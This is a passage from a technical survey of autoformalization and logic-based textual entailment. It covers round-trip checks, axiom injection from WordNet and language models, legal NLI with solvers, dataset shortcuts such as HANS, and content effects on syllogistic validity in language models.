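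One of their sentences is "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days, and on no other days." An earlier system translated the second half into a condition that is always true, so its formula required only tours on two consecutive days. Given this formula and a correct candidate, a solver could produce a schedule with tours on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, which satisfies the faulty formula but not the sentence. The mistake is much easier to see in the schedule than in the formula.

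This method has an advantage over voting because it includes the sentence itself in the comparison. But it still relies on the model's judgment of each situation and can only choose among the candidates it has. If they all contain the same mistake, they are equivalent and the solver can't find a counterexample. Ni and colleagues report that CLOVER with GPT-4o answered 46.8% of AR-LSAT questions correctly.

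### Translating the formula back

Round-trip checking needs only one candidate formalization. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model formalizes a sentence, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English version without seeing the original. The solver Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model examines both texts and both formulas, decides which of the three steps went wrong first, and explains the error. The system repairs that step, redoes any later ones, and tests again, up to three times.

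They tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, with a fixed vocabulary for each subject. The table shows the percentage of rules that passed the equivalence test. "Start again" means redoing all three translations after a failure.

| Rules and model | No repair | Start again | Targeted repair | Targeted repair, Claude finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | (same) |
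| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 85.7 | (same) |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

Targeted repair worked less well when GPT-5.2 had to find the fault, because it nearly always picked the original formalization. It did so largely because it was prompted to check that formalization first and stop at the first error.

These percentages overstate how much the formulas improved. Only a repair to the original formalization changes the formula the system will use, and Claude located the fault there in 25% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 32% for wildlife rules. The other repairs changed the English version or the second formula.

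A small human check supports this caution. One of the three researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the test results. He considered 13 of the 14 that had passed to be faithful, but also 8 of the 11 that had failed, so most failures in this sample were false alarms.

The more serious problem is that the equivalence test compares a formula with a second formula derived from it, and never uses the original sentence. If a model drops the exam from the certificate rule, an accurate back-translation is "Every student received a certificate", and formalizing that accurately gives the same wrong formula. If the last two steps were always accurate, every mistake in the first would pass. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the test misses a condition dropped this way, and describe a pass as evidence of faithfulness rather than a guarantee.

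Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence would expose the missing exam. Amrollahi and colleagues made this comparison with a small neural classifier, though only to evaluate their results. Across all their repair experiments, the classifier judged the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules that passed the equivalence test and 29% of those that failed. It is unreliable on legal prose, so some of those 16% are probably fine. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which deals with statements about program code, checks clause by clause whether each text covers the other.

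The two comparisons complement each other. If the back-translation accurately describes a wrong formula, it differs from the original text. If it instead describes what the formula should have meant, the texts match, but the second formula will probably differ from the first.

### A misreading that passes every test

An error can still pass both comparisons if the model makes it both when formalizing and when translating back into English. For example, a model that always confuses "if" with "only if" would formalize the MALLS sentence about relaxing vacations to mean that every relaxing vacation has scenery and activities. It would then translate the formula into English as "A vacation is relaxing if it includes scenery and activities", and formalize that sentence with the same reversal.

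| Check | What it compares | Why the reversed rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | The formula with the rules of the language | The formula is grammatical |
| Satisfiability | The formulas with one another | Nothing in the text contradicts the reversed rule |
| Voting | Answers from several attempts | Every attempt contains the reversal |
| Solver's counterexample | Two candidate formulas | The candidates are equivalent |
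| Round-trip equivalence | The formula with its re-formalization | Both are reversed |
| Back-translation | Two English texts | The texts say the same thing |

More samples from the same model won't help, but a different model might, since model families tend to make different errors, according to a survey by Brunello and colleagues. Different models may still misread the same sentence, especially one that people often misread too.

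### Directing human reviewers

People who know logic can compare a formula with its sentence directly, but their time is expensive. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello and colleagues tested whether a model could identify which formulas they should check first. The model receives a sentence, the vocabulary and the existing formula, and labels the formula correct, incorrect or uncertain. If the label is incorrect or uncertain, the model also proposes a replacement. Reviewers check the formulas labelled uncertain first, then those labelled incorrect, then those labelled correct.

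With Gemma 4 as the model, 90% of the FOLIO items were correct after reviewers had seen about 20% of them. If reviewers checked the original items in random order, they would have to see 76% to reach the same level, because 42.5% of the items were wrong and reviewers would have to find about three quarters of the errors. For MALLS, the shares to review were 5% and 76%.

Part of the reduction in reviewing comes from Gemma's replacements, many of which were correct before anyone reviewed them. When Gemma translated every FOLIO sentence from scratch and reviewers checked the results in random order, they had to review 61%. The drop from 61% to 20% therefore comes from judging and revising existing formulas and from reviewing them in a good order.

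The experiment used simulated reviewers who were assumed to correct every error they saw. Real reviewers are less reliable. In the audit that supplied the correct answers, the two experts at first disagreed on 9% of the FOLIO items about whether the original formula was right. The method also needs a model that rarely rejects correct formulas, since false alarms take up reviewers' time. Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO, but Brunello and colleagues advise measuring this rate on a small sample before using a new model or collection.

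Reviewers are least likely to see errors in the accepted formulas. Gemma accepted about half of the items in each collection, and over 97% of those were correct. That may be good enough for training data, but a proof can still fail if it depends on one of the incorrect formulas.

Feng and colleagues describe such an error from building their Lean version of the textbook. One rule of logic allows a proof to go from a statement about an arbitrary individual to the same statement about everything. The textbook adds a condition at the end of a long definition to ensure that the individual is arbitrary. An AI agent left this condition out, so the rule would have justified going from "y is a student" to "everything is a student". Lean accepted the definition and the project's early checks missed the error. Later, the agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that used the rule, and could not tell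 whether the proof was hard or the definition wrong. A human expert traced the failure to the missing condition. Over the whole project, experts spent about six months of working time on such problems and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

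## Supplying the knowledge a text leaves out

Even a perfect formalization may not be enough for a proof. If the three premises about Mia stay the same but the conclusion changes from "Mia received a certificate" to "Mia received a document", or ∃z(Document(z) ∧ Received(mia,z)), readers will still agree that it follows, because a certificate is a document.

The prover starts by assuming that nothing Mia received is a document. As before, it derives Certificate(c(mia,a)) and Received(mia,c(mia,a)), which mean that a certain thing is a certificate and that Mia received it. Under the assumption, this thing is not a document. The prover can go no further, because no clause connects Certificate with Document. There is even a countermodel, in which Mia received a certificate that isn't a document. The missing axiom is:

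∀x(Certificate(x) → Document(x))

With it, the prover derives Document(c(mia,a)), which contradicts the assumption and completes the proof.

Checks that compare formulas with sentences would not have helped, because the formulas contain no mistake. The missing axiom has to come from outside the text.

### A prover with a dictionary

In *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference*, Bos and Markert (2005) measured how often missing knowledge blocks proofs about news text. They translated the 800 test pairs of the first PASCAL contest, half of them entailments, into first-order logic and ran the prover Vampire on them. They wrote about 20 general axioms by hand, such as the rule that whoever performs an event is in the place where it happens. A program generated the rest from a CIA reference work on countries and from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and links specific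 terms to more general ones.

If WordNet listed A as a kind of B, the program added the axiom ∀x(A(x) → B(x)). One such axiom, that soaring is rising, let the theorem prover Vampire prove that "Crude oil prices soared to record levels" entails "Crude oil prices rise". If WordNet listed A and B as separate kinds of the same thing, the program added an axiom that nothing is both. This second kind of axiom is riskier, since a person can be both a swimmer and a teacher.

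The theorem prover Vampire found proofs for only 30 of the 800 pairs. About 23 of the proofs were correct, a precision of 77%, but they covered only 6% of the true entailments. Bos and Markert attribute the low coverage mainly to missing knowledge. In one pair, four firefighters died when their vehicle drifted onto the shoulder of a highway and struck a parked truck. Vampire could not prove that they died in a car accident, because it had no axiom classifying such a collision as a car accident.

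Bos and Markert used a model builder to recover some of these cases. It constructs a small situation in which the text is true, and another in which the text and the hypothesis are both true. If the hypothesis adds nothing, the two situations should contain the same number of individuals. In the firefighter example, the numbers were 11 and 12, a difference small enough to suggest entailment. A second measure, model size, multiplies the number of individuals by the number of relations between them.

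They also computed word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that the text contains or that WordNet links to words in the text, with rare words counting more. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, on 567 other pairs to combine these measures into an answer.

| Information given to the decision tree | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proofs only | 52.0% |
| Proofs and model sizes | 56.2% |
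| Word overlap and sentence lengths | 56.9% |
| All of these | 57.7% |
| All of these, and the type of pair | 61.2% |

The systems in the contest scored between 50% and 59%, and guessing would score 50%. Using model sizes raised the share of true entailments that the system found from 6% to 74%, but it also produced many false alarms. Word overlap worked well only on pairs taken from news articles about the same event, where it was right 83% of the time. The best result used a label stating which of seven applications a pair came from, which text outside a contest doesn't have.

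The extra answers are also harder to justify than answers backed by proofs. A difference of one individual is statistical evidence for entailment, but it doesn't identify the missing fact about car accidents.

### Looking up words when a proof stalls

WordNet relates more than 150,000 words, far too many to turn into axioms for every problem. In 2017, Martínez-Gómez and colleagues extended ccg2lambda so that it looks for an axiom only when a proof stalls. In the Mia example, the goal Document(z) would match nothing in the premises, although they establish that she received a certificate. The system would look in WordNet for a relation between "certificate" and "document", add it as an axiom and restart the proof. This is a form of *abduction*, the search for assumptions that would complete a proof.

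In *Combining Axiom Injection and Knowledge Base Completion for Efficient Natural Language Inference*, Yoshikawa and Noji (2019) reran this method on SICK, the collection of short descriptive sentences. With word lookup, the system proved 64% of the provable problems, up from 48%, while precision fell only from 98.9% to 97.2%. But each problem took an average of 9.2 seconds, up from 3.8.

To save time, Yoshikawa and Noji replaced the lookup with a small neural model that scores possible relations. It represents each word and each relation as a list of 50 complex numbers. The score for a first word s, a relation r and a second word o is:

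score(s, r, o) = σ(Re(Σᵢ sᵢ · rᵢ · ōᵢ))

The model first reverses the sign of the imaginary part of each number in o's list (ō). It then multiplies the three numbers at each position i, adds up the products, and keeps the real part (Re). The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Reversing the sign allows word order to affect the score, so "a certificate is a kind of document" can score high while "a document is a kind of certificate" scores low.

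The model learned from about 1.66 million relations, mostly extracted from WordNet. When a proof stalls, the system scores pairs of predicates from the premises and the open goals, and adds an axiom for each relation that scores above 0.4. This matched the accuracy of the lookup and took 4.0 seconds per problem. Part of the time saved came from a change that lets Coq accept new axioms without restarting.

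The model can also generate candidate relations that WordNet doesn't list. In one SICK problem, the system had to decide whether "A couple of white dogs are running and jumping along a beach" entails "Two dogs are playing on the beach". It proved the entailment with three axioms: a couple is two, whatever is along something is on it, and running is playing. The answer is right, but hardly anyone would accept the last axiom as a general truth.

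Yoshikawa and Noji also give the example of the axiom that no parent is a child. This is plausible if "child" means a young person, but false if it means somebody's son or daughter. Their axioms connect words rather than particular meanings because they considered existing programs for telling meanings apart too unreliable.

The system made 76 mistakes on 500 SICK problems. Four came from parsing, one from a time-out and 71 from problems with knowledge about words. Only around five of the 71 involved a false axiom, and most of the others involved a missing one. These figures understate the general problem because SICK mainly tests knowledge about words and doesn't test common sense, such as "John jumped into the lake" entailing "John is wet".

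### Learning axioms from solved problems

Dictionaries contain few phrases. Yanaka and colleagues give the example of "A lady is cutting up some meat precisely", which entails that a woman is cutting the meat into pieces. WordNet provides the link between "lady" and "woman", but the proof still stalls because the premise mentions no pieces. Their 2018 system collects the unproved part of the conclusion and pairs it with what the premise states about the same event. The result is a new axiom:

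∀y((cut(y) ∧ up(y) ∧ precisely(y)) → ∃x(into(y,x) ∧ piece(x)))

The word "precisely" is unnecessary here, and it stops the axiom from applying when someone cuts up meat carelessly.

The system learned 9,445 axioms in this way from training problems labeled entailment or contradiction. Adding them to the word axioms raised recall from 64% to 77% but lowered precision from 97% to 84%, so accuracy rose only about one point. One bad axiom came from a pair in which "a man on a yellow sport bike" became "a biker on a yellow sport bike". The shared words cancelled out, leaving the axiom that every man is a biker. The system then classified "A man is jumping into an empty pool" as contradicting "There is no biker jumping in the air".

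LangPro can learn word relations by running part of its proof procedure backwards. It normally closes a branch of a proof with a known fact, such as that halting entails terminating. Abzianidze (2020), in *Learning as Abduction*, took training problems that LangPro had failed to prove and had it find relations that would close all the remaining branches. Several sets of relations usually work, so he added filters:

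- The two terms must belong to the same word class.
- The relation must not conflict with known facts or with the sentences. A sentence about baby pandas, for instance, rules out "no baby is a panda".
- Adding the set must solve more training problems than it spoils.
- Small sets take priority over larger ones.

LangPro learned 312 relations. Abzianidze judged them out of context and found 27% correct, 29% wrong, and 29% correct only in reverse, such as "looking at something entails staring at it". Whether the remaining 16% were correct depended on the context. Accuracy on new SICK problems still rose from 83.0% to 84.4%, though precision fell from 97.6% to 94.3%.

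Mostly false facts could improve the results because the training and test problems come from the same collection. If its annotators treated "look at" and "stare at" as interchangeable in the training problems, they probably did so in the test problems too. The gain therefore shows that the relations suit SICK, and it may not carry over to other texts.

Some of the false relations come from mistaken labels. Abzianidze cites a SICK problem labeled as a contradiction, with a monkey brushing a dog in one sentence and not brushing a bulldog in the other. To explain this label, LangPro learned that every dog is a bulldog.

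### Rules with weights

An ordinary axiom allows no exceptions, but much everyday knowledge has them. *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (Beltagy, Roller and colleagues, 2017) therefore gives each rule a weight and replaces the prover with Markov logic, which calculates probabilities. A situation's score is e raised to the total weight of the rule instances it satisfies, and its probability is that score divided by the sum of the scores of all possible situations.

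Suppose the text establishes that something is a certificate, and the rule that certificates are documents has weight w. A situation in which the thing is a document satisfies the rule and scores eʷ, while one in which it isn't scores 1. If nothing else affects the question, the probability that it is a document is eʷ/(eʷ + 1). A weight of 0 gives 50%, a weight of 2.2 gives 90%, and an infinite weight makes the rule an ordinary axiom.

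The system finds the rules it needs by using a version of resolution that cancels whatever the two sentences share. For example, from "An ogre loves a princess" and "A monster loves a princess", it derives the rule that ogres are monsters. A trained classifier then estimates how likely the rule is to be correct, using WordNet and distributional similarity (a measure of how often two words appear in similar contexts).

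Similarity alone is a poor guide to entailment. "Trumpet" and "guitar" appear in similar contexts, but no trumpet is a guitar. Beltagy and colleagues found that pairs with a similarity above 0.9 were less likely to be entailments than pairs between 0.7 and 0.9. They also examined 170 pairs that a classifier using only similarity had wrongly accepted as entailments. In 67 of them, the words named two kinds of the same thing, and in 33 they were opposites.

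The classifier's rules raised accuracy on SICK from 73.4% to 83.0%. With hand-checked labels for the rules instead, the system reached 95.5%, so most of its remaining mistakes came from misjudged rules. Once the other components were in place, weights raised accuracy only from 83.9% to 84.3%.

The table compares the main results on SICK. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| System | Added knowledge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
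|---|---|---|---|---|
| ccg2lambda | None | 98.9 | 48.1 | 77.3 |
| ccg2lambda | WordNet lookup | 97.2 | 63.6 | 83.6 |
| ccg2lambda | Neural scores | 96.3 | 64.4 | 83.6 |
| ccg2lambda | Lookup and learned phrases | 84.2 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| LangPro | WordNet | 97.6 | 62.2 | 83.0 |
| LangPro | WordNet and learned relations | 94.3 | 67.9 | 84.4 |
| Markov logic | No classifier rules | – | – | 73.4 |
| Markov logic | Best combination | – | – | 85.1 |

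The best versions score within two points of one another, and a neural network of the same period scored 87.1%. The logic systems differ much more in what a reader can inspect. A reader can see which axioms a proof used in ccg2lambda and LangPro. In the Markov logic system, many rules may contribute to the output probabilities, which a trained classifier then turns into a label.

### Asking a language model

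A language model can supply the fact that a certificate is a document without a dictionary or a set of training problems. In 2024, Toroghi and colleagues built this into the proof procedure with LLM-based Theory Resolution. Ordinary resolution cancels a statement only against its exact negation, but their method can also cancel "this is a certificate" against "this is not a document" if the language model gives a high enough probability that the first rules out the second. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) points out that the method relies heavily on such probabilities.

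*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver's feedback to guide the search for missing facts. A language model suggests commonsense facts, the system adds promising ones to the problem, and the solver tries again. On logic problems from which the researchers had removed some commonsense information, the method did considerably better than earlier ones. But each of those problems had originally been complete, so a short list of facts was sure to solve it, which isn't guaranteed for a news article or a contract.

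Models notice that something is missing more easily than they work out which facts matter. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tested both abilities on axioms from SNOMED CT, a medical terminology. Models detected incomplete sets of axioms with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.93. Their ability to pick out the relevant axioms among those that remained fell by up to 38% as more went missing.

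The facts that models write are not always true either. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b write axioms for two collections of inference problems. The two models differed considerably in how factual their axioms were, and both did worse on the collection designed to be difficult for models. The study then gave the axioms to a language model instead of a prover. Using them only on problems where they seemed helpful raised accuracy by 3.87% to 8.5%. However, the paper treats identifying those problems without outside help as unsolved, so these gains may be hard to achieve in practice.

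*LLM-ARC* (2024) describes the opposite danger, that a model asked to fill a gap will add more than the text's author intended. Its system tries to prevent this with prompt instructions and tests of what the finished formulas imply.

A more cautious method accepts only rules that labelled examples support. The system in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) learns rules from short stories with questions and answers, without using the language model's common sense. It solved 17 of the tasks in bAbI, a set of simple story questions. It had trouble with stories that track objects over time, because answering those questions requires several unstated facts at once, such as that someone who receives a gift then has it.

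### Finding and removing a wrong axiom

Suppose the source supplies the implication in the wrong direction, as ∀x(Document(x) → Certificate(x)), which makes every document a certificate. If the text also mentions that Leo received a document, the prover will conclude that he received a certificate.

A consistency check on the text and the axioms won't catch this unless the text also mentions a document that isn't a certificate.

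The proof is more useful, because it records which axioms it used. Someone checking the answer about Leo would see a single outside assumption, that every document is a certificate, and could reject it without knowing any logic. Deleting that axiom and rerunning the prover shows whether the answer depended on it. If the prover still finds a proof, the new proof needs the same check, because it may use another bad axiom.

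A large collection of learned axioms needs automatic testing. Developers can run the system on labelled problems, trace each false proof to its axioms and remove those that do more harm than good. LangPro's filter applies a similar test before accepting new relations. But these tests remove only axioms that lower the score, and LangPro kept many false ones that didn't. The tests can even favour false axioms when the labels are wrong, as in the bulldog example.

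Deleting an axiom can also remove correct inferences. Yanaka and colleagues suggest narrowing the biker axiom to cover only a man on a bike, which would keep the original proof and block the false one. With weighted rules, a developer can lower the weight instead, but the rule will still somewhat influence every problem where it applies.

Missing axioms are harder to find than wrong ones. A wrong axiom that leads to a false "yes" appears in the proof, but when a missing axiom leads to "unknown", the only evidence is the goals that the prover couldn't prove.

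### Unstated assumptions in contracts

In legal texts, people can disagree about whether an axiom is missing. *Know Your Limits* relabelled 400 examples from ContractNLI, a collection of inference problems based on real non-disclosure agreements. The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. Under the stricter rule used for relabelling, a conclusion follows only if the clause alone makes its negation impossible. This moved 71 examples from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, while only 18 moved out of neutral.

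In one example, the clause allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The conclusion is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. That follows only if we assume the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, so the example is neutral under the strict rule.

In another example, the clause covers all information, however it is disclosed or recorded, and the conclusion is that confidential information may include spoken information. The researchers apply the rule strictly and label this neutral too, because nothing in the clause identifies speaking as a form of disclosure. By that standard, "Mia received a document" would also be neutral. Annotators found the boundary hard to apply. Two of them agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were between entailment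 and neutral.

The researchers then compared three ways of answering. In the first, a language model labeled the example directly. In the second, the model wrote formulas and predicted the solver's answer. In the third, the researchers ran the solver Z3 on the model's formulas. The table shows the two most common kinds of error as percentages of all examples. It omits Claude and Llama because their published solver errors don't add up to their overall error rates.

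| Model | Neutral called entailment: direct | Neutral called entailment: solver | Entailment called neutral: direct | Entailment called neutral: solver | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 | 15.6 |

When the models answered directly, they mostly erred by accepting conclusions that the clause didn't fully support. With the solver, more of the errors were incorrect "neutral" answers. *Know Your Limits* attributes the unsupported conclusions to models filling gaps with unstated assumptions, and the incorrect "neutral" answers to assumptions missing from the formulas. But a translation error can also block a proof, as with AlgebraExam and Exam, and these percentages don't separate translation errors from missing assumptions.

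Prompting models to write the relevant legal assumptions as formulas didn't solve the problem, because the models invented some of what they added, such as axioms about permissions for a clause that required each party to return materials on request.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 83.0% accuracy when it reported the verdict itself and 74.5% when the researchers ran the solver. Its reported verdicts therefore often differed from the solver's. All five models had this problem, answering "entailment" or "contradiction" where running the code gave "neutral". The researchers suspect that the higher accuracy depends on unchecked assumptions. Yet they scored these answers against their own strict labels, so Claude's informal judgments were closer to the experts' reading of the clauses than its formulas were. Still, a reader who trusts the reported verdict won't find its justification in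 the formulas.

### Who decides which assumptions to allow

Systems that take axioms from a language model usually assume that everyone would accept them. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* disputes this and defines the probability of a conclusion as the proportion of people for whom it follows from the premises together with their own commonsense beliefs. Its system estimates this proportion and answers "true" if it is above 0.5.

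Relying on what most people assume works well for everyday text, since the PASCAL definition of entailment also depends on what people would typically conclude. It works less well for contracts, because what most people assume about confidential information may differ from what the parties agreed or what a court would accept. Readers who see the answer "true" also can't tell whether 51% or 99% of people would agree, unless the system reports the number.

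Experts can instead write the assumptions into the problem. For *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) took entailment problems based on real texts and had a group of experts identify the missing premises. If a prover fails on such a problem, the gap in the text can no longer explain the failure. But the collection has only 150 problems.

*Know Your Limits* proposes a way to save experts time. When the solver returns "neutral", it would search for the smallest sets of assumptions that would change the verdict, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. In the example about permitted uses, the lawyer would decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The lawyer wouldn't have to list all the relevant background knowledge in advance or check the whole document.

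The researchers haven't tested this proposal, and it would need reliable formulas. If a model had dropped a condition from the clause, the solver might return "entailment" and the lawyer would never see a question. Mismatched names would be easier to catch. In the Mia problem, which uses both AlgebraExam and Exam, the smallest missing assumption would be that algebra exams are exams, which anyone could confirm.

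## Learned models without a prover: tolerance of noisy language, shortcuts and unreliable explanations

Suppose the text about Mia came from a chat message: "every student who passes an exam gets a certifcate. mia took algebra last week and passed". A reader or a good language model would still conclude that Mia received a certificate, but a grammar-based pipeline would probably fail. It would treat "certifcate" as a new predicate, unrelated to Certificate, and it would need an axiom to connect "gets" with "received". Because "passed" has no object, the parser would also have to work out that Mia passed algebra, and the pipeline would need another axiom to classify algebra as an exam.

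### Why small differences do little harm

A prover can use two formulas together only if their symbols match exactly, but a language model doesn't need an exact match. The model splits the text into tokens, represents each token as a list of numbers, and repeatedly adjusts each list using the lists for the tokens around it. "Certifcate" splits into different tokens from "certificate", but in a sentence about students and exams, its adjusted numbers usually end up close to those for the correct spelling, because the training text contained many misspelled words in ordinary contexts. The same process handles paraphrase, because "gets" and "received" occur in similar surroundings, and ellipsis, because the numbers for "passed" can take in information from "algebra" earlier in the sentence.

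Missing premises cause little trouble for a similar reason. The training text is full of people taking algebra exams, so nobody has to write the axiom. One missing fact can stop a proof, but a network combines many weak clues for each answer, and losing one often only lowers the right label's score a little.

This tolerance can also make a model miss differences that matter. "Algebra exam" and "geometry exam" also appear in similar contexts, so a model has to learn that the difference matters when the question is which exam Mia passed. A prover keeps the two apart automatically. A model can also add premises that the text's author would reject, which is one explanation for why models accepted unsupported conclusions about contracts.

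### A comparison on the same noisy problems

Abzianidze states that learned systems are more robust than logic-based ones but doesn't measure the difference. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) measured something close to it in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They had seven language models solve 520 short reasoning problems in three ways: by answering directly, by writing a chain of thought first, and by writing formulas for a prover. They then put irrelevant sentences in front of each problem and ran the models again.

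Some of the added sentences came from Wikipedia, such as one giving the distance between two Indian towns. Others came from FOLIO and looked like premises, such as "All dresses are clothes". The rest were trivial truths, such as "True is not false". None of them changed the correct answer, and the prompts included a warning that the text might contain irrelevant details.

Averaged over the seven models, both direct answers and chains of thought stayed between 73% and 74% correct. The prover route started at about the same level and lost between 4 and 11 percentage points. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in the study:

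| Problems | Chain of thought | Formulas and prover |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 84% |
| With a Wikipedia sentence | 80% | 82% |
| With a sentence that looks like a premise | 81% | 73% |
| With a trivial truth | 82% | 79% |

These losses came from translation rather than the prover, since an extra premise about dresses can't invalidate a proof about something else. The models mostly left the Wikipedia sentences out of their formulas but tried to formalize the other kinds of noise, and for "True is not false" they used symbols that the formal language didn't define. If the solver rejected even one formula, the system answered the problem at random. Three of the weaker models wrote acceptable formulas for at most 37% of the noisy problems. When the solver accepted the formulas, this method was more accurate than plain answers for most kinds of noise, though the accepted problems may have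 been easier.

The experiment added noise only as complete sentences, so the results don't show how either method performs with misspelling or ellipsis. Both methods relied on a language model to read the text, and a hand-built grammar might have suffered more. The evidence on naturally occurring text is mixed. On the real contract clauses in *Know Your Limits*, the solver scored below direct answers for four of five models but well above them for Claude.

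### Shortcuts in the training data

A network trained on labelled pairs learns whatever predicts the labels, which may have little to do with entailment. In the collection that Bowman and colleagues published in 2015, crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label. To check whether this had left traces, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentences. Whether a conclusion follows depends on the premise, so the classifier should have got about a third of the labels right. It got 67% right on that collection and 53% on MultiNLI.

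The workers often used words like "nobody" and "no" to write contradictions, and often replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", to write entailments. A classifier that has learned these patterns could correctly label "Mia received no certificate" as a contradiction without reading anything about her exam.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether classifiers use a different shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the conclusion appear in the premise. This shortcut works on most collections because few of their pairs combine high overlap with a conclusion that doesn't follow. In the paper's test set, HANS, overlap is always complete, but only half of the conclusions follow. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor".

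BERT, a leading neural model at the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI after training on it. On HANS, it answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the true entailments right and most of the others wrong. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data largely fixed the problem, which suggests that the network could represent the difference between payer and payee but that training on MultiNLI had not required it to.

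Logic-based systems can also learn errors from labels. LangPro learned from a mislabelled problem that every dog is a bulldog. But that rule appears in a human-readable list, whereas Gururangan and McCoy had to design experiments to find out what their classifiers had learned.

Current language models are less exposed to these shortcuts, because people usually prompt them without training them on one collection's labels. Some indirect evidence also suggests that they don't rely on word overlap. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) included arguments like "It must be raining or snowing. Therefore, it must be raining". Every word of the conclusion is in the premise, so a rule based on overlap would wrongly accept the argument. Models that reasoned in writing did well on the group of problems that contains this pattern. But there were only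 20 problems of this type, and the researchers didn't design them to test for overlap. The old collections have also been public for years, so a high score on them now may partly reflect memorization.

### When a plausible conclusion looks valid

A conclusion can be true without following from the premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives the example of concluding that cars have engines because cars need oil and anything with an engine needs oil. People tend to accept such arguments because they believe the conclusion, and to reject valid arguments whose conclusion they don't believe. Psychologists call this a content effect.

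Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for it in ten open-weight models. They generated 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion built from words like "all", "some" and "no". Some had true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", and others false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". The models had to judge only whether the conclusion followed. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-32B:

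| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100.0% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect by averaging a model's gain in accuracy on valid arguments when the conclusion is true and its gain on invalid arguments when the conclusion is false. A score of 1 means that plausibility alone decides the answer. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, the gains were 39.1 and 30.5 points, for a score of 0.348. With a chain of thought, its score fell to 0.096. The same change lowered the score of Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to write long reasoning, from 0.213 to 0.014.

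They also looked for the cause inside the models. They recorded a model's internal numbers just before it gave its verdict, averaged them over the arguments it called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. This gives a direction that represents "valid" as opposed to "invalid". They computed a second direction in the same way from statements the model called true or false. The two were quite similar, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for other distinctions, such as harmful and harmless, were nearly unrelated to validity. Pushing the internal numbers towards "true" could also change a verdict from "invalid" to "valid", so the overlap affects the answers.

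When the models reasoned in writing, the bias in their answers mostly disappeared, but the directions stayed about as similar. Written steps seem to help a model work around the confusion without removing it.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains of thought often inherit the bias of direct answers. In one failure, the model's reasoning treated the fact that birds aren't cows as settling whether the argument was valid. The experiment limited each answer to 512 tokens, which may have left some models little room to correct themselves. Small models remain prone to this bias, which *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found to be strong in the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.

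Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models of very different sizes. On average, accuracy was 10.8 points higher when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and 46.9 for the worst. The large gaps are hard to interpret because the weak models may have rejected too many arguments. Half of the test consists of nonsense arguments about "blargs" and "zimons", whose conclusions count as unbelievable, and most of the conflict cases are valid arguments. A program that rejected every argument without reading it would therefore show a gap of about 52 points. The small gaps of the best models are more informative, and they fit the pattern in Bertolazzi's results.

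Using a prover doesn't necessarily remove the effect. Hoppe and colleagues inserted a "not" into premises so that they contradicted common sense, as in a text stating that all men are immortal. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points on average, whether the model answered in words or wrote formulas for the prover. The prover uses only the formulas it is given, so the model must have dropped the "not" when writing them. However, part of the drop may come from the test itself, because always answering "false" would score 65% on the original problems but only 50% on the altered ones.

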